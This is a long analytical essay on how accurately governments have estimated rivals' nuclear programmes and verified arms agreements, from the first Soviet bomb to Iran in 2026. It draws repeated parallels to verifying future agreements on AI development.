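Britain, France and Germany restored UN sanctions in September 2025, partly because Iran had not clarified what had happened to its uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, an Associated Press report. Iran and the IAEA had agreed earlier that month on how to resume inspections, but Iran stopped carrying out the agreement after the sanctions were restored. On 20 November, the IAEA's board demanded more information about the stockpile and Iran declared the agreement dead, so the effort to force Iran to account for its uranium had left inspectors with less access.

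In February 2026 the IAEA noticed regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of the tunnel entrance at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of its most highly enriched uranium. The agency asked to inspect the site and Iran refused. Dawn reported that the IAEA and Western powers believed most of Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent was intact, and that Washington wanted Iran to give it up (*UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*). American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

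Trump has said he went to war to prevent an Iranian bomb. The missing uranium was part of that dispute, but uncertainty about the stock does not fully explain the attack. Israel and the United States had also attacked in June 2025, when inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent and, according to a published American assessment from that year, Iran was not building a weapon. Iran's ability to enrich enough uranium for a bomb very quickly, together with distrust of its intentions, was enough to prompt that earlier attack.

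Iran may have helped provoke the first attack on it by trying to benefit from its short breakout time. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026), a study of the regional war from 2023 to 2025, argues that Iran's leaders probably thought until about April 2024 that being close to a bomb gave them an advantage. They took visible steps to improve their ability to make weapons-grade uranium. The study concludes that the programme ultimately made Iran less secure.

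A truce in the second war began on 7 April 2026, and in May American intelligence still put Iran nine to twelve months from a bomb. Reuters' sources said this was partly because the campaign had concentrated on conventional military targets. Some American officials were considering ground operations to seize or destroy the uranium. In June, Iran reaffirmed in a memorandum with the United States that it would not develop nuclear weapons, but the two sides had already been working on a preliminary deal that would leave nuclear issues for later, according to The Express Tribune (2026).

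In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years (The Times of Israel, *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*). The same month, a report raised alarm about Pickaxe Mountain, a nuclear site that Trump had repeatedly threatened to strike (Al-Monitor, *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?*, 2026). By November the State Department was offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. On 12 November Trump suggested that he did not need a deal to end the war. A week later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" inspectors (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

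Iran says it cannot return to normal inspections while the United States is threatening to bomb its nuclear sites. Russia and China back it, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. Like Saddam, Iran could have reason to obstruct inspectors even without a weapons programme, because the United States and Israel could use their reports to choose targets. Its refusal is therefore weaker evidence of a covert programme than it would be in peacetime. A state asked to disclose its data centres to a rival that had threatened to attack them would have the same reason to refuse.

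In October 2026 the Congressional Research Service said that the current estimate of how long Iran would need to turn its uranium into a weapon was unclear.

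## Worst-case planning in the Cold War and how often estimates missed

To find out how often estimates of weapons programmes are wrong, researchers have to score the estimates for many countries, including both famous cases such as Iraq and Iran and some that hardly anyone now argues about.

### Scoring estimates of nuclear programmes

The political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount studied American estimates of foreign nuclear programmes in *Misestimation* (2014). An earlier conference paper, *Misunderestimation* (2006), covers sixteen of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. American agencies overestimated these programmes much more often than they underestimated them or got them right. Koch reports in *Weapons grade* that in 2010 Montgomery counted nine overestimates in sixteen cases, including Libya, North Korea and Iran.

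Montgomery's main explanation is that analysts' conclusions tend to follow existing policy. In the 1990s, when Washington had some diplomatic contact with North Korea, the agencies thought the country was on course for a few plutonium bombs. Relations worsened in the early 2000s, and the agencies then warned of a uranium enrichment programme as well. Montgomery considered that warning dubious, but in November 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a plant with about 2,000 centrifuges. The plant shows that an apparent overestimate can look much better once more evidence emerges, though it doesn't prove that the agencies had been right about North Korea's progress years earlier. The timing of the warning also fits another explanation, that alarming intelligence made the policy harsher.

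A single score for each state also doesn't show whether the direction of error changed over time. The United States underestimated Iraq before 1991 and overestimated it in 2002.

Alex Bollfrass, another political scientist, found nearly the opposite. He compared American, British and German intelligence on nuclear programmes during the Cold War, and wrote in Good Authority that the American and British estimates were correct well over 90 per cent of the time. He also found that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. If 7 per cent of estimates were wrong and the errors followed that ratio, fewer than one estimate in 150 would have been too high.

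The two results are less contradictory than they look, because Montgomery counted countries and Bollfrass counted estimates. An agency that correctly reports every year that a country has no bomb project, then gets the crucial date wrong, has made many correct estimates and only one error. For a government worried about breakout time, that error may matter more than all the correct estimates.

Accuracy can also change quickly. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller, 2021) examined close to 200 American assessments from 1957 to 1966 of whether other countries intended to build nuclear weapons. Almost 80 per cent of the testable assessments were correct, but accuracy rose from very low in the early ones to very high in the later ones. Miller concludes that the agencies learned from their first failures. The CIA also tried to learn from a failure after 1991, but it overcorrected.

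*Separating isotope facts from fallacies* examines American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina, including some estimates of breakout time in the same sense used for AI. In July 1965 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee reported that India could test a nuclear device 12 to 18 months after deciding to. According to the study, this overestimated what India could do. In 1969 the committee thought India was unlikely to start a weapons programme within five years, and promised ministers six months' warning of an atmospheric test. The British gave no warning before India tested a device underground in May 1974.

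Across both countries, the agencies usually described existing capabilities accurately but were much worse at predicting what governments would do next. They did not generally exaggerate, but they overestimated India when they expected it to race China or Pakistan. The same expectation also led them to underestimate India. Shortly before the 1974 test, British analysts thought India was unlikely to develop weapons unless it saw a new threat from either rival. American and British analysts also assumed that India would keep its promises about foreign-supplied reactors, but India used plutonium from one of those reactors in its device.

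### The first Soviet bomb

The most serious early American underestimate was of the Soviet nuclear program, even though the United States watched the Soviet Union more closely than any other country. In October 1946, American intelligence expected a Soviet atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. The estimate became less accurate with further analysis. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memorandum to President Truman, gave mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest that was even "remotely possible". Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, notes that the agency repeated these dates in a report on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its bomb.

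A planner who had ignored the probable date and prepared for the earliest one would still have been ten months too late. An explicit worst case from June 1947 did little better. Its writers assumed that Soviet engineers could at best match the Manhattan Project's pace, and concluded that January 1950 was the "absolute lower limit" for a single bomb. But the Soviet Union had stolen American secrets, recruited German scientists and read what Washington had published about the project. It also knew that a bomb could work. Developers who copy an AI capability that others have demonstrated have some of the same advantages.

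The analysts had given uranium the most weight. The United States controlled nearly all the known high-grade ore, Western governments restricted exports of equipment, and pre-war geological surveys suggested that Soviet deposits were poor. In early 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when all American producers together made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use outside nuclear work, and the quantity implied that Soviet plants could be producing up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

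CIA analysts confirmed that the calcium was suitable, and wartime aerial photographs supported what the source said about the works. But the agency believed that the Soviet Union had only about 2,700 tons of uranium oxide in stocks and reserves, and concluded that a programme that large was impossible. Soviet miners were already working deposits in the Urals that Western analysts didn't know about. An estimate of a rival's AI chips could fail in the same way if analysts trusted export controls so much that they dismissed signs of a larger stock.

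General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, expected the Soviet Union to take 20 years to build an atomic bomb, and Truman thought it would never succeed, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*.

Some officials had hedged anyway. Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission wanted a way to detect foreign tests so that the country would not suffer an "atomic Pearl Harbor". The National Security Archive records that an interim monitoring network was operating routinely by the spring of 1949, when intelligence analysts still thought a Soviet test was years away. The network was a cheap hedge that threatened nobody, and it detected the Soviet explosion within days, so the government did not have to learn about the bomb from Stalin.

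Truman's larger response came in January 1950, when he ordered work on a hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear weapon in August 1953, nine months after the first American test and again sooner than Washington expected, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*.

### Forecasts with numbers attached

Counts of nuclear estimates depend on a researcher's judgement of what each report meant, but forecasts are easier to score when analysts attach a number to each one. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that a Canadian intelligence unit made between March 2005 and December 2011. The unit covered the Middle East and Africa, and Barnes had worked for its parent organisation (Yirka, 2014, *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*). Each forecast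 had a probability from 0 to 10 out of 10, and subject experts judged whether the event had happened.

The forecasts were on the right side of even odds 94 per cent of the time. A stricter measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting an event that happened as 1 and one that did not as 0. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and someone who always said 50 per cent would score 0.25. The Canadian analysts scored 0.074. Mandel and Barnes left out forecasts that were too vague to score, but when they added each kind back with middling values, the score rose to no more than 0.097.

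The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. They gave likely events too low a probability and unlikely events too high a one, especially on hard or important questions. Mandel and Barnes corrected this by replacing each forecast f with

t = f^a / (f^a + (1 − f)^a),

where the best value of a was 2.2. The formula turns a forecast of 75 per cent into 92 per cent, and one of 10 per cent into less than 1 per cent.

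That last change would matter to a government deciding whether to hedge. In the earlier example, hedging was worthwhile if the chance of a fast breakout was above 2 per cent. An official who accepted the analysts' estimate of 10 per cent would therefore hedge, but would decide against it after applying the correction.

Applying the correction to breakout times would be rash, though. The Canadian forecasts looked ahead about a year at most, and one published example is that two countries were very unlikely to start a war within six months. Forecasters can do well on such questions by expecting little to change. A secret weapons programme may take years, and the people running it try to mislead forecasters. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up covering 3,622 forecasts, found no sign that easy topics explained the good results, but its topics were also general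 geopolitics. Analysts can be overconfident about when a secret weapons programme will succeed, as the CIA's "remotely possible" date for the Soviet bomb shows.

### Weapons built against the worst case

During the Cold War, American planners often prepared for more Soviet weapons than existed. The bomber and missile gap figures below come mostly from the essay *Are you really in a race?*, which draws on the memoirs of Daniel Ellsberg, then a nuclear analyst at the RAND Corporation. ICBMs are intercontinental ballistic missiles.

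| Episode | What planners assumed | What was true | What the United States built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomber gap, 1954–57 | Hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers | About 30 M-4 bombers in 1956, and 93 ever made | More than 2,500 bombers |
| Missile gap, 1957–61 | Several hundred Soviet ICBMs by 1960–61, and thousands later | Four ICBMs at one site in 1961 | 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 missile submarines by 1967 |
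| Soviet missile defence, 1960s | A possible nationwide system | A small system around Moscow | Missiles with several warheads each, from 1970 |
| Team B, 1976 | About 500 Soviet Backfire bombers by 1984 | Fewer than half that number | No single weapon, but support for the build-up of the 1980s |

Fears of a missile gap began after the Soviet Union successfully tested an ICBM in August 1957, more than a year before the United States did, and launched Sputnik that October. American agencies estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could make and assumed that Moscow would order that many. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by claiming that his factories were producing missiles like sausages, but his government had decided in 1958 against a large early force. The US Army and Navy dissented from the high estimates, and British analysts made better ones from much the same raw intelligence.

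Ellsberg says that the American estimate of 1961 put the Soviet force at four missiles, when the United States had about forty. But the declassified estimate of September 1961 gives 10 to 25 launchers, which is still a tiny fraction of the earlier forecasts. Khrushchev's bluff worked for about four years, until American satellites photographed enough of the Soviet Union to expose it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* cites the engineer Missy Cummings, who argues that a state could fake advances in AI fairly easily, and that rivals might then spend heavily to match them.

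Robert McNamara, who became defence secretary in 1961, explained in a speech in September 1967 why he had built so many missiles. He had no evidence that the Soviet Union planned a massive force, but it had the industry to build one, and he said a strategic planner had to prepare for the "worst plausible case". He admitted that with better information about Soviet plans, the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal. He defended the decision but thought it must have influenced what the Soviet Union built next. He said that a build-up by either side, or even the realistic possibility of one, would set off a reaction by the other. In the same speech, he announced a new missile defence system intended to protect against China.

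McNamara's department had by then made worst-case planning routine. Intelligence agencies gave planners a range for future Soviet forces. The planners checked whether American forces could survive a surprise attack and destroy the Soviet Union even if Soviet forces exceeded the top of that range. They called this case the "greater-than-expected threat". It could combine several unwelcome developments, each unlikely on its own, such as more accurate Soviet missiles and a strong missile defence.

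Fear of Soviet missile defences helped to justify putting several warheads on each American missile, so that a defender would have too many targets to hit. Some analysts thought the Tallinn line, a large network of Soviet interceptor sites, might stop missiles, but it turned out to be for shooting down aircraft. In 1972 the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited each country to two small defensive sites. This removed much of the reason for the extra warheads, but the United States kept deploying them. The Soviet Union began deploying its own multiple-warhead missiles in the mid-1970s, and by the end of the decade American planners feared that these could destroy American missiles in the ground.

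The Team B exercise brought worst-case reasoning into the intelligence estimates themselves. Critics of the CIA believed it was underrating the Soviet threat, and in 1976 its director, George H. W. Bush, let panels of outside experts examine the same intelligence the agency used. The most influential panel, led by the historian Richard Pipes, concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking military superiority and thought it could fight and win a nuclear war. The panel found no evidence that the Soviet navy could detect submarines other than by sound, and suggested that this lack of evidence might mean the navy had already deployed such a system in secret. Some American analysts later reasoned the same way about Iraq.

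Team B members later campaigned for higher defence spending, and several joined the Reagan administration. It is hard to say how much of the 1980s build-up they caused, because spending had started to rise under President Carter and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had also changed opinion.

Soviet leaders planned against the worst case as well. They assumed that the United States would cheat on the Biological Weapons Convention, which both countries signed in 1972. But President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, and his administration had destroyed the American stock. The Soviet Union then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly because of this false belief, according to *Are you really in a race?* The convention had no inspections that could have corrected the belief. This is the closest Cold War parallel to a state breaking an AI agreement because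 it wrongly believes that its rival is already breaking it, though the Soviet military may have wanted the weapons anyway.

### Garthoff's critique and the case for early decisions

Raymond Garthoff worked on Soviet estimates at the CIA and later helped negotiate the first agreements limiting strategic arms. He accepted that planners should sometimes test their forces against a worst case, but objected to using one as a description of the enemy. Planners who describe the enemy this way pile one pessimistic assumption on another, and may treat what the enemy could do as evidence of what it intends. If they build weapons in response, they give the enemy a reason to behave as they feared. Garthoff later reviewed Team B's declassified report and found that virtually all its criticisms of the official estimates were wrong, and that its errors made the Soviet Union look more dangerous.

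One reply to Garthoff is that American intelligence also underestimated the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, earlier than American intelligence had expected. In the second half of the 1960s, after the embarrassment of the missile gap, American intelligence repeatedly underestimated how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would deploy. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter used these low forecasts to argue against the idea that American exaggeration had driven an arms race.

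Another defence of worst-case planning is that weapons take years to build. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival could field a new missile force three years after deciding to, and an effective answer would take five. Even a government that detected the decision on the first day would be two years late, so it would have to start building on the basis of a forecast. The *Bulletin* article criticises mistaken races but makes a similar concession about the Manhattan Project. Many of the project's scientists feared a German bomb, although Hitler had decided against a crash programme in June 1942. The article still judges that they were right to urge the American project, given how little they knew.

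But long lead times are a better reason to start early than to build a large force. A government can design a weapon, build a factory or train crews, then wait for better evidence before it orders a thousand missiles. Satellites made waiting safer from 1960 onwards, because Soviet missile silos took a long time to dig and were visible from above. Satellite images showed how many silos the Soviet Union had begun, but not how many it would begin next, which is partly why the forecasts of the later 1960s were still too low. A covert AI project may give no such visible warning while it is under way. If so, McNamara's argument for acting on what a rival could do would be harder to dismiss than it was in his own case.

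### How far each side's arming drove the other's

McNamara's account of action and reaction implies that doubt about a rival can be enough to start an arms race. The historical record partly supports this. Fear of a missile gap led the United States to speed up its missile programme, and large Soviet deployments followed in the mid-1960s, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown Moscow how far behind it was. The United States also developed missiles with multiple warheads to counter Soviet missile defences, and the Soviet Union copied them.

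The sequence fits less well on closer inspection. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union chose not to rush its missiles, even though it faced a very large American bomber force. The United States stopped adding to its missile numbers in 1967, yet Soviet numbers kept rising for years. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, complained in 1979 that the Soviet Union had built whether the United States was building or cutting. Wohlstetter (1974) disputed the belief that each major innovation pushed budgets up in an irreversible "ratchet", pointing out that American spending on strategic forces had fallen since the early 1960s.

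Domestic interests explain some of the American buildup that the rivalry with the Soviet Union does not. By the autumn of 1961 the Kennedy administration knew that the missile gap did not exist, but it still approved a thousand Minuteman missiles. Kennedy had campaigned on the gap, the Air Force wanted several times as many missiles, and Congress would probably have resisted a much smaller number. Multiple warheads had supporters in the Air Force, the Navy and the weapons laboratories before the Tallinn line provided a strategic argument for them, and they kept that support after the ABM Treaty weakened the argument. Domestic politics may also have biased the estimates, since more hawkish presidents tended to receive reports that overstated the Soviet arsenal.

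The Soviet Union faced similar pressures. In the late 1960s, two of its missile design bureaus fought so bitterly over which should build the next ICBM that the leadership ordered both designs. American analysts who saw two new missiles being tested could easily have taken them for a sign of Soviet ambition, even though one existed largely because of the dispute between the bureaus.

These interests and the fear of the rival reinforced each other, so historians cannot easily separate their effects. A service that wanted a weapon had to persuade a president and Congress to pay for it, and when estimates of Soviet forces were uncertain, it could cite the highest figure. After better intelligence removed the missile gap as an argument in 1961, the United States still built most of the missiles that the gap had helped to justify.

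## Arms agreements signed while doubts remained

Cold War governments that armed themselves based on worst-case assumptions about each other also signed arms agreements, usually without being sure that the other side would comply. These agreements are the most direct test of the claim that doubt about a rival is enough to prevent or break an agreement.

### The test ban, 1958 to 1963

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union said it would stop testing nuclear weapons if the United States and Britain did the same. All three had stopped by that November, after a rush of last-minute tests. The moratorium had no treaty or inspectors, yet it held for nearly three years, according to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023). By 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to resume testing and some officials in Washington feared the Soviet Union was already testing in secret, but President Kennedy held off.

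The Soviet Union then ended the moratorium in a public broadcast on 30 August 1961, so the United States knew immediately. One of the Soviet negotiators later said his country had resumed testing because the United States was ahead. Kennedy ordered underground tests within a week, but the first American test in the atmosphere came on 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the broadcast. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a State Department digest of the records, shows that much of the delay was political. Kennedy's advisers disagreed about whether to test, and Britain hesitated to lend the Pacific island he wanted to use.

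The three countries had meanwhile been negotiating a permanent ban. According to the American diplomat James Goodby, Soviet scientists had agreed to a monitoring system at technical talks in 1958. But seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors. The two sides argued for years about how many visits to allow. The figures below come from the Office of the Historian and TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*.

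| Date | American position (visits a year) | Soviet position (visits a year) |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | Inspections still required | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 4 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | Dropped for a narrower treaty | None |

The figures for December 1962 came from a confused exchange. The American negotiator Arthur Dean had spoken informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. Dean said he had suggested eight to ten inspections, but Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy to accept an offer of two to four.

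A simple calculation shows why seismology could not settle the number. Suppose that seismographs recorded 100 unexplained tremors a year and inspectors chose which to visit at random. (The 100 is invented.) If *t* of the tremors were secret tests and inspectors made *k* visits, the chance of missing every test would be C(100 − *t*, *k*) / C(100, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. The chance of visiting at least one test site would be:

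| Visits a year | One secret test | Five secret tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 14% |
| 7 | 7% | 31% |
| 20 | 20% | 68% |

Inspectors would do better by visiting the most suspicious tremors first. But only 100 visits would give certainty, and no scientist could say whether a 31 per cent chance of exposure would deter Khrushchev. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes both sides' numbers as political judgements about how much doubt to accept. One example it gives is "decoupling", or muffling an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but opponents of a ban assumed it would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig such a cavity unnoticed.

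On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer to allow two or three inspections. He had long said that more than three would amount to spying. The American and British envoys didn't argue, and instead proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which needed no inspections on Soviet soil. The three governments signed the treaty on 5 August, and the US Senate later approved it by 80 votes to 19.

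Doubt therefore narrowed the agreement but did not prevent it. The United States also hedged. It could still test underground, was preparing larger underground tests that same month, and had insisted on a clause allowing a country to withdraw if another's nuclear test threatened its security. The wider ban faced obstacles besides ignorance, since the Joint Chiefs had opposed even the moratorium. The narrower ban attracted Moscow for reasons other than confidence in verification. The American envoy, Averell Harriman, thought Khrushchev mainly wanted to isolate China, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Governments did not sign a comprehensive ban until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

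### A standard short of certainty

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Reagan administration said the treaty offered "effective verification". Hafemeister's *Presidential Report to the Congress* records that Paul Nitze, who had led the early negotiations, defined this as detecting any militarily significant violation in time for the United States to respond and deny the other side the benefit.

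Nitze's definition is the response-window condition with a minimum size added. If *x* is the size of a violation and *x*\* is the smallest that would matter militarily, verification is effective when

D(*x*) ≤ B(*x*) − R for every *x* ≥ *x*\*.

A demand for certainty would set *x*\* at a single missile. Nitze rejected that demand in a speech a week after the signing, reprinted in the CIA's declassified file *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988). He admitted that the Soviet Union might hide a missile. Only inspections anywhere, at any time and with no right of refusal could offer hope of ruling that out, and Washington did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same right in America. But he argued that the Soviet army could not test hidden missiles, train crews on them or maintain bases for them without being noticed, and that the missiles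 would not be a significant force without testing, trained crews and bases.

That argument would be weaker for AI, because engineers could test a secret model in the building where they trained it, and copies of it would not decay in storage.

The Soviet Union declared 650 SS-20s, mobile missiles with three warheads each, but critics of the treaty could cite a much higher figure. The Defense Intelligence Agency's estimate was 1,000 to 1,200, according to a newspaper report in the CIA's file. The CIA and the State Department had estimated 550 to 600 the year before. Senator Jesse Helms accused the Soviet Union of hiding up to 300. Defence Secretary Frank Carlucci answered that hidden missiles would soon lose their military value without tests, and the Senate approved the treaty in May 1988. The Soviet Union later destroyed 654 SS-20s, and no hidden force has come to light. The Defense Intelligence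 Agency's estimate was therefore apparently too high by 50 to 80 per cent, and the other agencies' was too low by about 10 to 15 per cent.

American intelligence did miss some missiles of another type. In early 1990 East Germany announced that it was destroying its SS-23s, and Washington learned that three of Moscow's allies had such missiles, 72 in all. The Soviet Union had destroyed 239 of its own, so the Americans had not known about nearly a quarter of the total. The US government concluded that Moscow had negotiated in bad faith. Hafemeister, who worked for the Senate committee that reviewed the treaties, points out that American negotiators had not asked about missiles held by allies, partly because they didn't want to discuss similar ones in West Germany. Washington pressed for the SS-23s to be destroyed but did not delay its next treaty over them.

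That treaty, START, was signed in 1991 and cut long-range nuclear weapons. It was harder to verify than an outright ban because it still permitted most types of weapon in limited numbers. Inspectors had to count the weapons of a permitted type to prove a violation, rather than rely on a single sighting as they could with a banned missile. In 1992, Secretary of State James Baker added a second test to Nitze's definition, that verification should also reveal patterns of small violations that posed no immediate risk.

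Under this standard, officials decide which violations matter, and they can also wrongly conclude that a violation occurred. In 1987 six American agencies split three to three on whether the Soviet Union had broken a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests. The answer depended on how much the rock at the Soviet test site changed the seismic signal. President Reagan broke the tie by charging a "likely" violation. His successor withdrew the charge in 1990, after measurements at the Soviet site in 1988, and the treaty entered into force that December. Hafemeister called the process politicised, but he was not a neutral observer, because he had been the State Department's technical lead on the question and State was one of the three agencies that saw no probable violation.

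### South Africa's missing uranium

Governments joining an AI agreement would have to account for chips and models they already had. South Africa faced a similar problem after it secretly built six nuclear bombs and part of a seventh. It took them apart and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. That October, it sent the IAEA a list of its nuclear material that did not mention the bombs.

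Inspectors wanted to know whether the list included all the highly enriched uranium that South Africa had ever made. They first calculated a balance for each enrichment plant, in which the U-235 that went in should equal the total in the enriched product, the waste and the equipment. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported "apparent discrepancies" in the balances at both plants.

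The plant operators had measured the product carefully but had treated the waste as nearly worthless. Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, shows how much this mattered at the pilot plant, which had made the uranium for the bombs. It left about 370,600 kg of waste containing an average of 0.456 per cent U-235, with a standard deviation of 0.071 percentage points. Two standard deviations therefore come to

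2 × 0.00071 × 370,600 kg ≈ 526 kg of U-235.

The paper's summary gives the uncertainty as 256 kg, but its data support 526 kg. By Cochran's figures, a bomb of the South African type needed about 55 kg of U-235, so the uncertainty was equivalent to nine bombs. South African officials said the actual discrepancy was less than a fifth of 526 kg, which could still have been nearly enough for two bombs.

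The inspectors then rebuilt the plant's history from its operating records. IAEA rules required countries to keep records for only five years, but South Africa had kept 15 years' worth. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews by an American national laboratory, inspectors recall going through the records with hand calculators. Laboratories in several countries tested samples of the paper and ink to check that the records were as old as they appeared. The inspector who estimated the plant's output told PNNL that he learned what South Africa had declared only after giving his own figure. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) found it "reasonable to conclude" that the declared amount matched what the plant could have made.

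An AI developer's training logs could serve the same purpose, but a forger can give a digital file any date. Inspectors could trust such logs only if they were protected from tampering when they were created.

Physical access had not been enough for inspectors to discover South Africa's weapons programme. In 1992 they visited an air force range in the Kalahari where South Africa had dug two shafts for a nuclear test. Their hosts described a building there as a store and workshop. The inspectors found no evidence of nuclear testing, and no test had taken place. President F.W. de Klerk disclosed the programme in March 1993, the day after officials finished destroying most of its classified documents.

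Even then the inspectors could not resolve every doubt. South Africa had kept no records of the natural and depleted uranium that went into the programme, or of how it dismantled its first device. The discrepancy at the second plant remained unresolved. The inspectors helped burn the weapons records, but one of them told PNNL that they could not know whether copies existed. According to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, the IAEA's statement for 2010 was the first to include a finding that South Africa had no undeclared nuclear material.

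Foreign governments could tolerate this gap in South Africa's accounts partly because the country had given up its bombs by choice and let inspectors go wherever they asked. A similar gap in Iraq's accounts in 2002 would have looked like proof of a hidden programme.

### A convention without inspections

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, so Western governments did not confidently detect the Soviet breach until about 17 years after the signing. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth, but they had no detailed account from inside the programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

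The United States stayed in the convention throughout, which counts against the claim that doubt leads states to leave agreements. It still had its nuclear arsenal, so a Soviet violation did not threaten to leave it defenceless. But the Soviet Union also stayed while cheating, partly out of mistrust. An agreement can thus remain formally in force after mistrust has defeated its purpose, and a count of collapsed treaties would miss such cases.

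The convention still has no system of inspections. Daley cites work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe on one reason for this, which is that a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, often in a plant full of commercial secrets. Talks on adding inspections also failed because of disputes over business confidentiality, research on defences, and export controls. Daley places AI data centres between biology and missile silos. They are large and visible, but the same chips can do permitted and forbidden work, and an inspector who checks them may learn things that a rival could exploit. (Andrew Coe and Vaynman use this tension to explain why arms control is rare.)

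### How later agreements ended

Inspections under the INF Treaty stopped in May 2001, ten years after the last missiles were destroyed, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2020). The United States learned of a Russian violation after 2010. By 2017 it was considering responses that included new missiles of its own, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The lack of inspections may have made cheating easier, but the United States withdrew in August 2019 because it was confident that Russia was cheating. According to Anderson and Nelson (2019), the deeper cause was that the treaty suited the late Cold War and both governments had since changed their views on what such missiles were for.

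New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. A speaker in *Senate Hearing 115-795*, held in 2018, complained that Russia had violated three of four agreements. The US government believed at the time that Russia was complying with the fourth, New START. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, citing Western support for Ukraine, but said it would keep to the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 because the two governments had already used the one extension it allowed.

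American knowledge of Russian forces got worse in New START's last years, largely because of the political breakdown. The United States had left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 to build missile defences, and it left the Iran deal when inspectors knew Iran's declared stock well. Ignorance of the other side's forces was not the main reason any of these agreements ended.

### Agreements that left no record

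The cases so far probably make doubt look less harmful than it is, because most of them are agreements that governments managed to sign. Suppose that rival states could have reached 100 agreements. Doubt stops 80 of them before serious talks begin, and later breaks two of the 20 that are signed. Someone who studied only the signed agreements would find that doubt had defeated one in ten, when it had defeated 82 out of 100. (These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.)

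CNA's study includes both failed and successful cooperation, which reduces selection bias. But no list can include proposals that officials never made because they assumed nobody could verify them. The comprehensive test ban is unusual because the talks went on long enough to leave a detailed record of what was lost because of doubts about verification.

Negotiators also chose what to limit partly based on what they could check. They counted missiles in silos and left underground tests out of the 1963 test ban treaty. Signed agreements therefore come disproportionately from cases where doubt was already fairly small. An AI agreement would have to cover whatever makes a forbidden capability possible, including methods that nobody can count.

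The record may also be somewhat biased in the other direction, since some failures it attributes to doubts about verification may have had other causes. An official who dislikes an agreement for other reasons can call it unverifiable, and Daley warns that opponents of an AI agreement could present any conceivable way of cheating as proof that verification is hopeless.

The signed agreements also left each side able to survive cheating by the other. When Nitze defended the INF Treaty, he noted that about 4,000 American nuclear warheads would remain in Europe. Daley observes that such treaties rested partly on parity and mutual vulnerability, and that an AI race might offer no similar basis for agreement if the winner could gain a lasting monopoly. No government had to accept doubt about a violation that it expected to be decisive and permanent under any of the agreements described here.

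## Security dilemma theory: when arming out of fear makes both sides less safe

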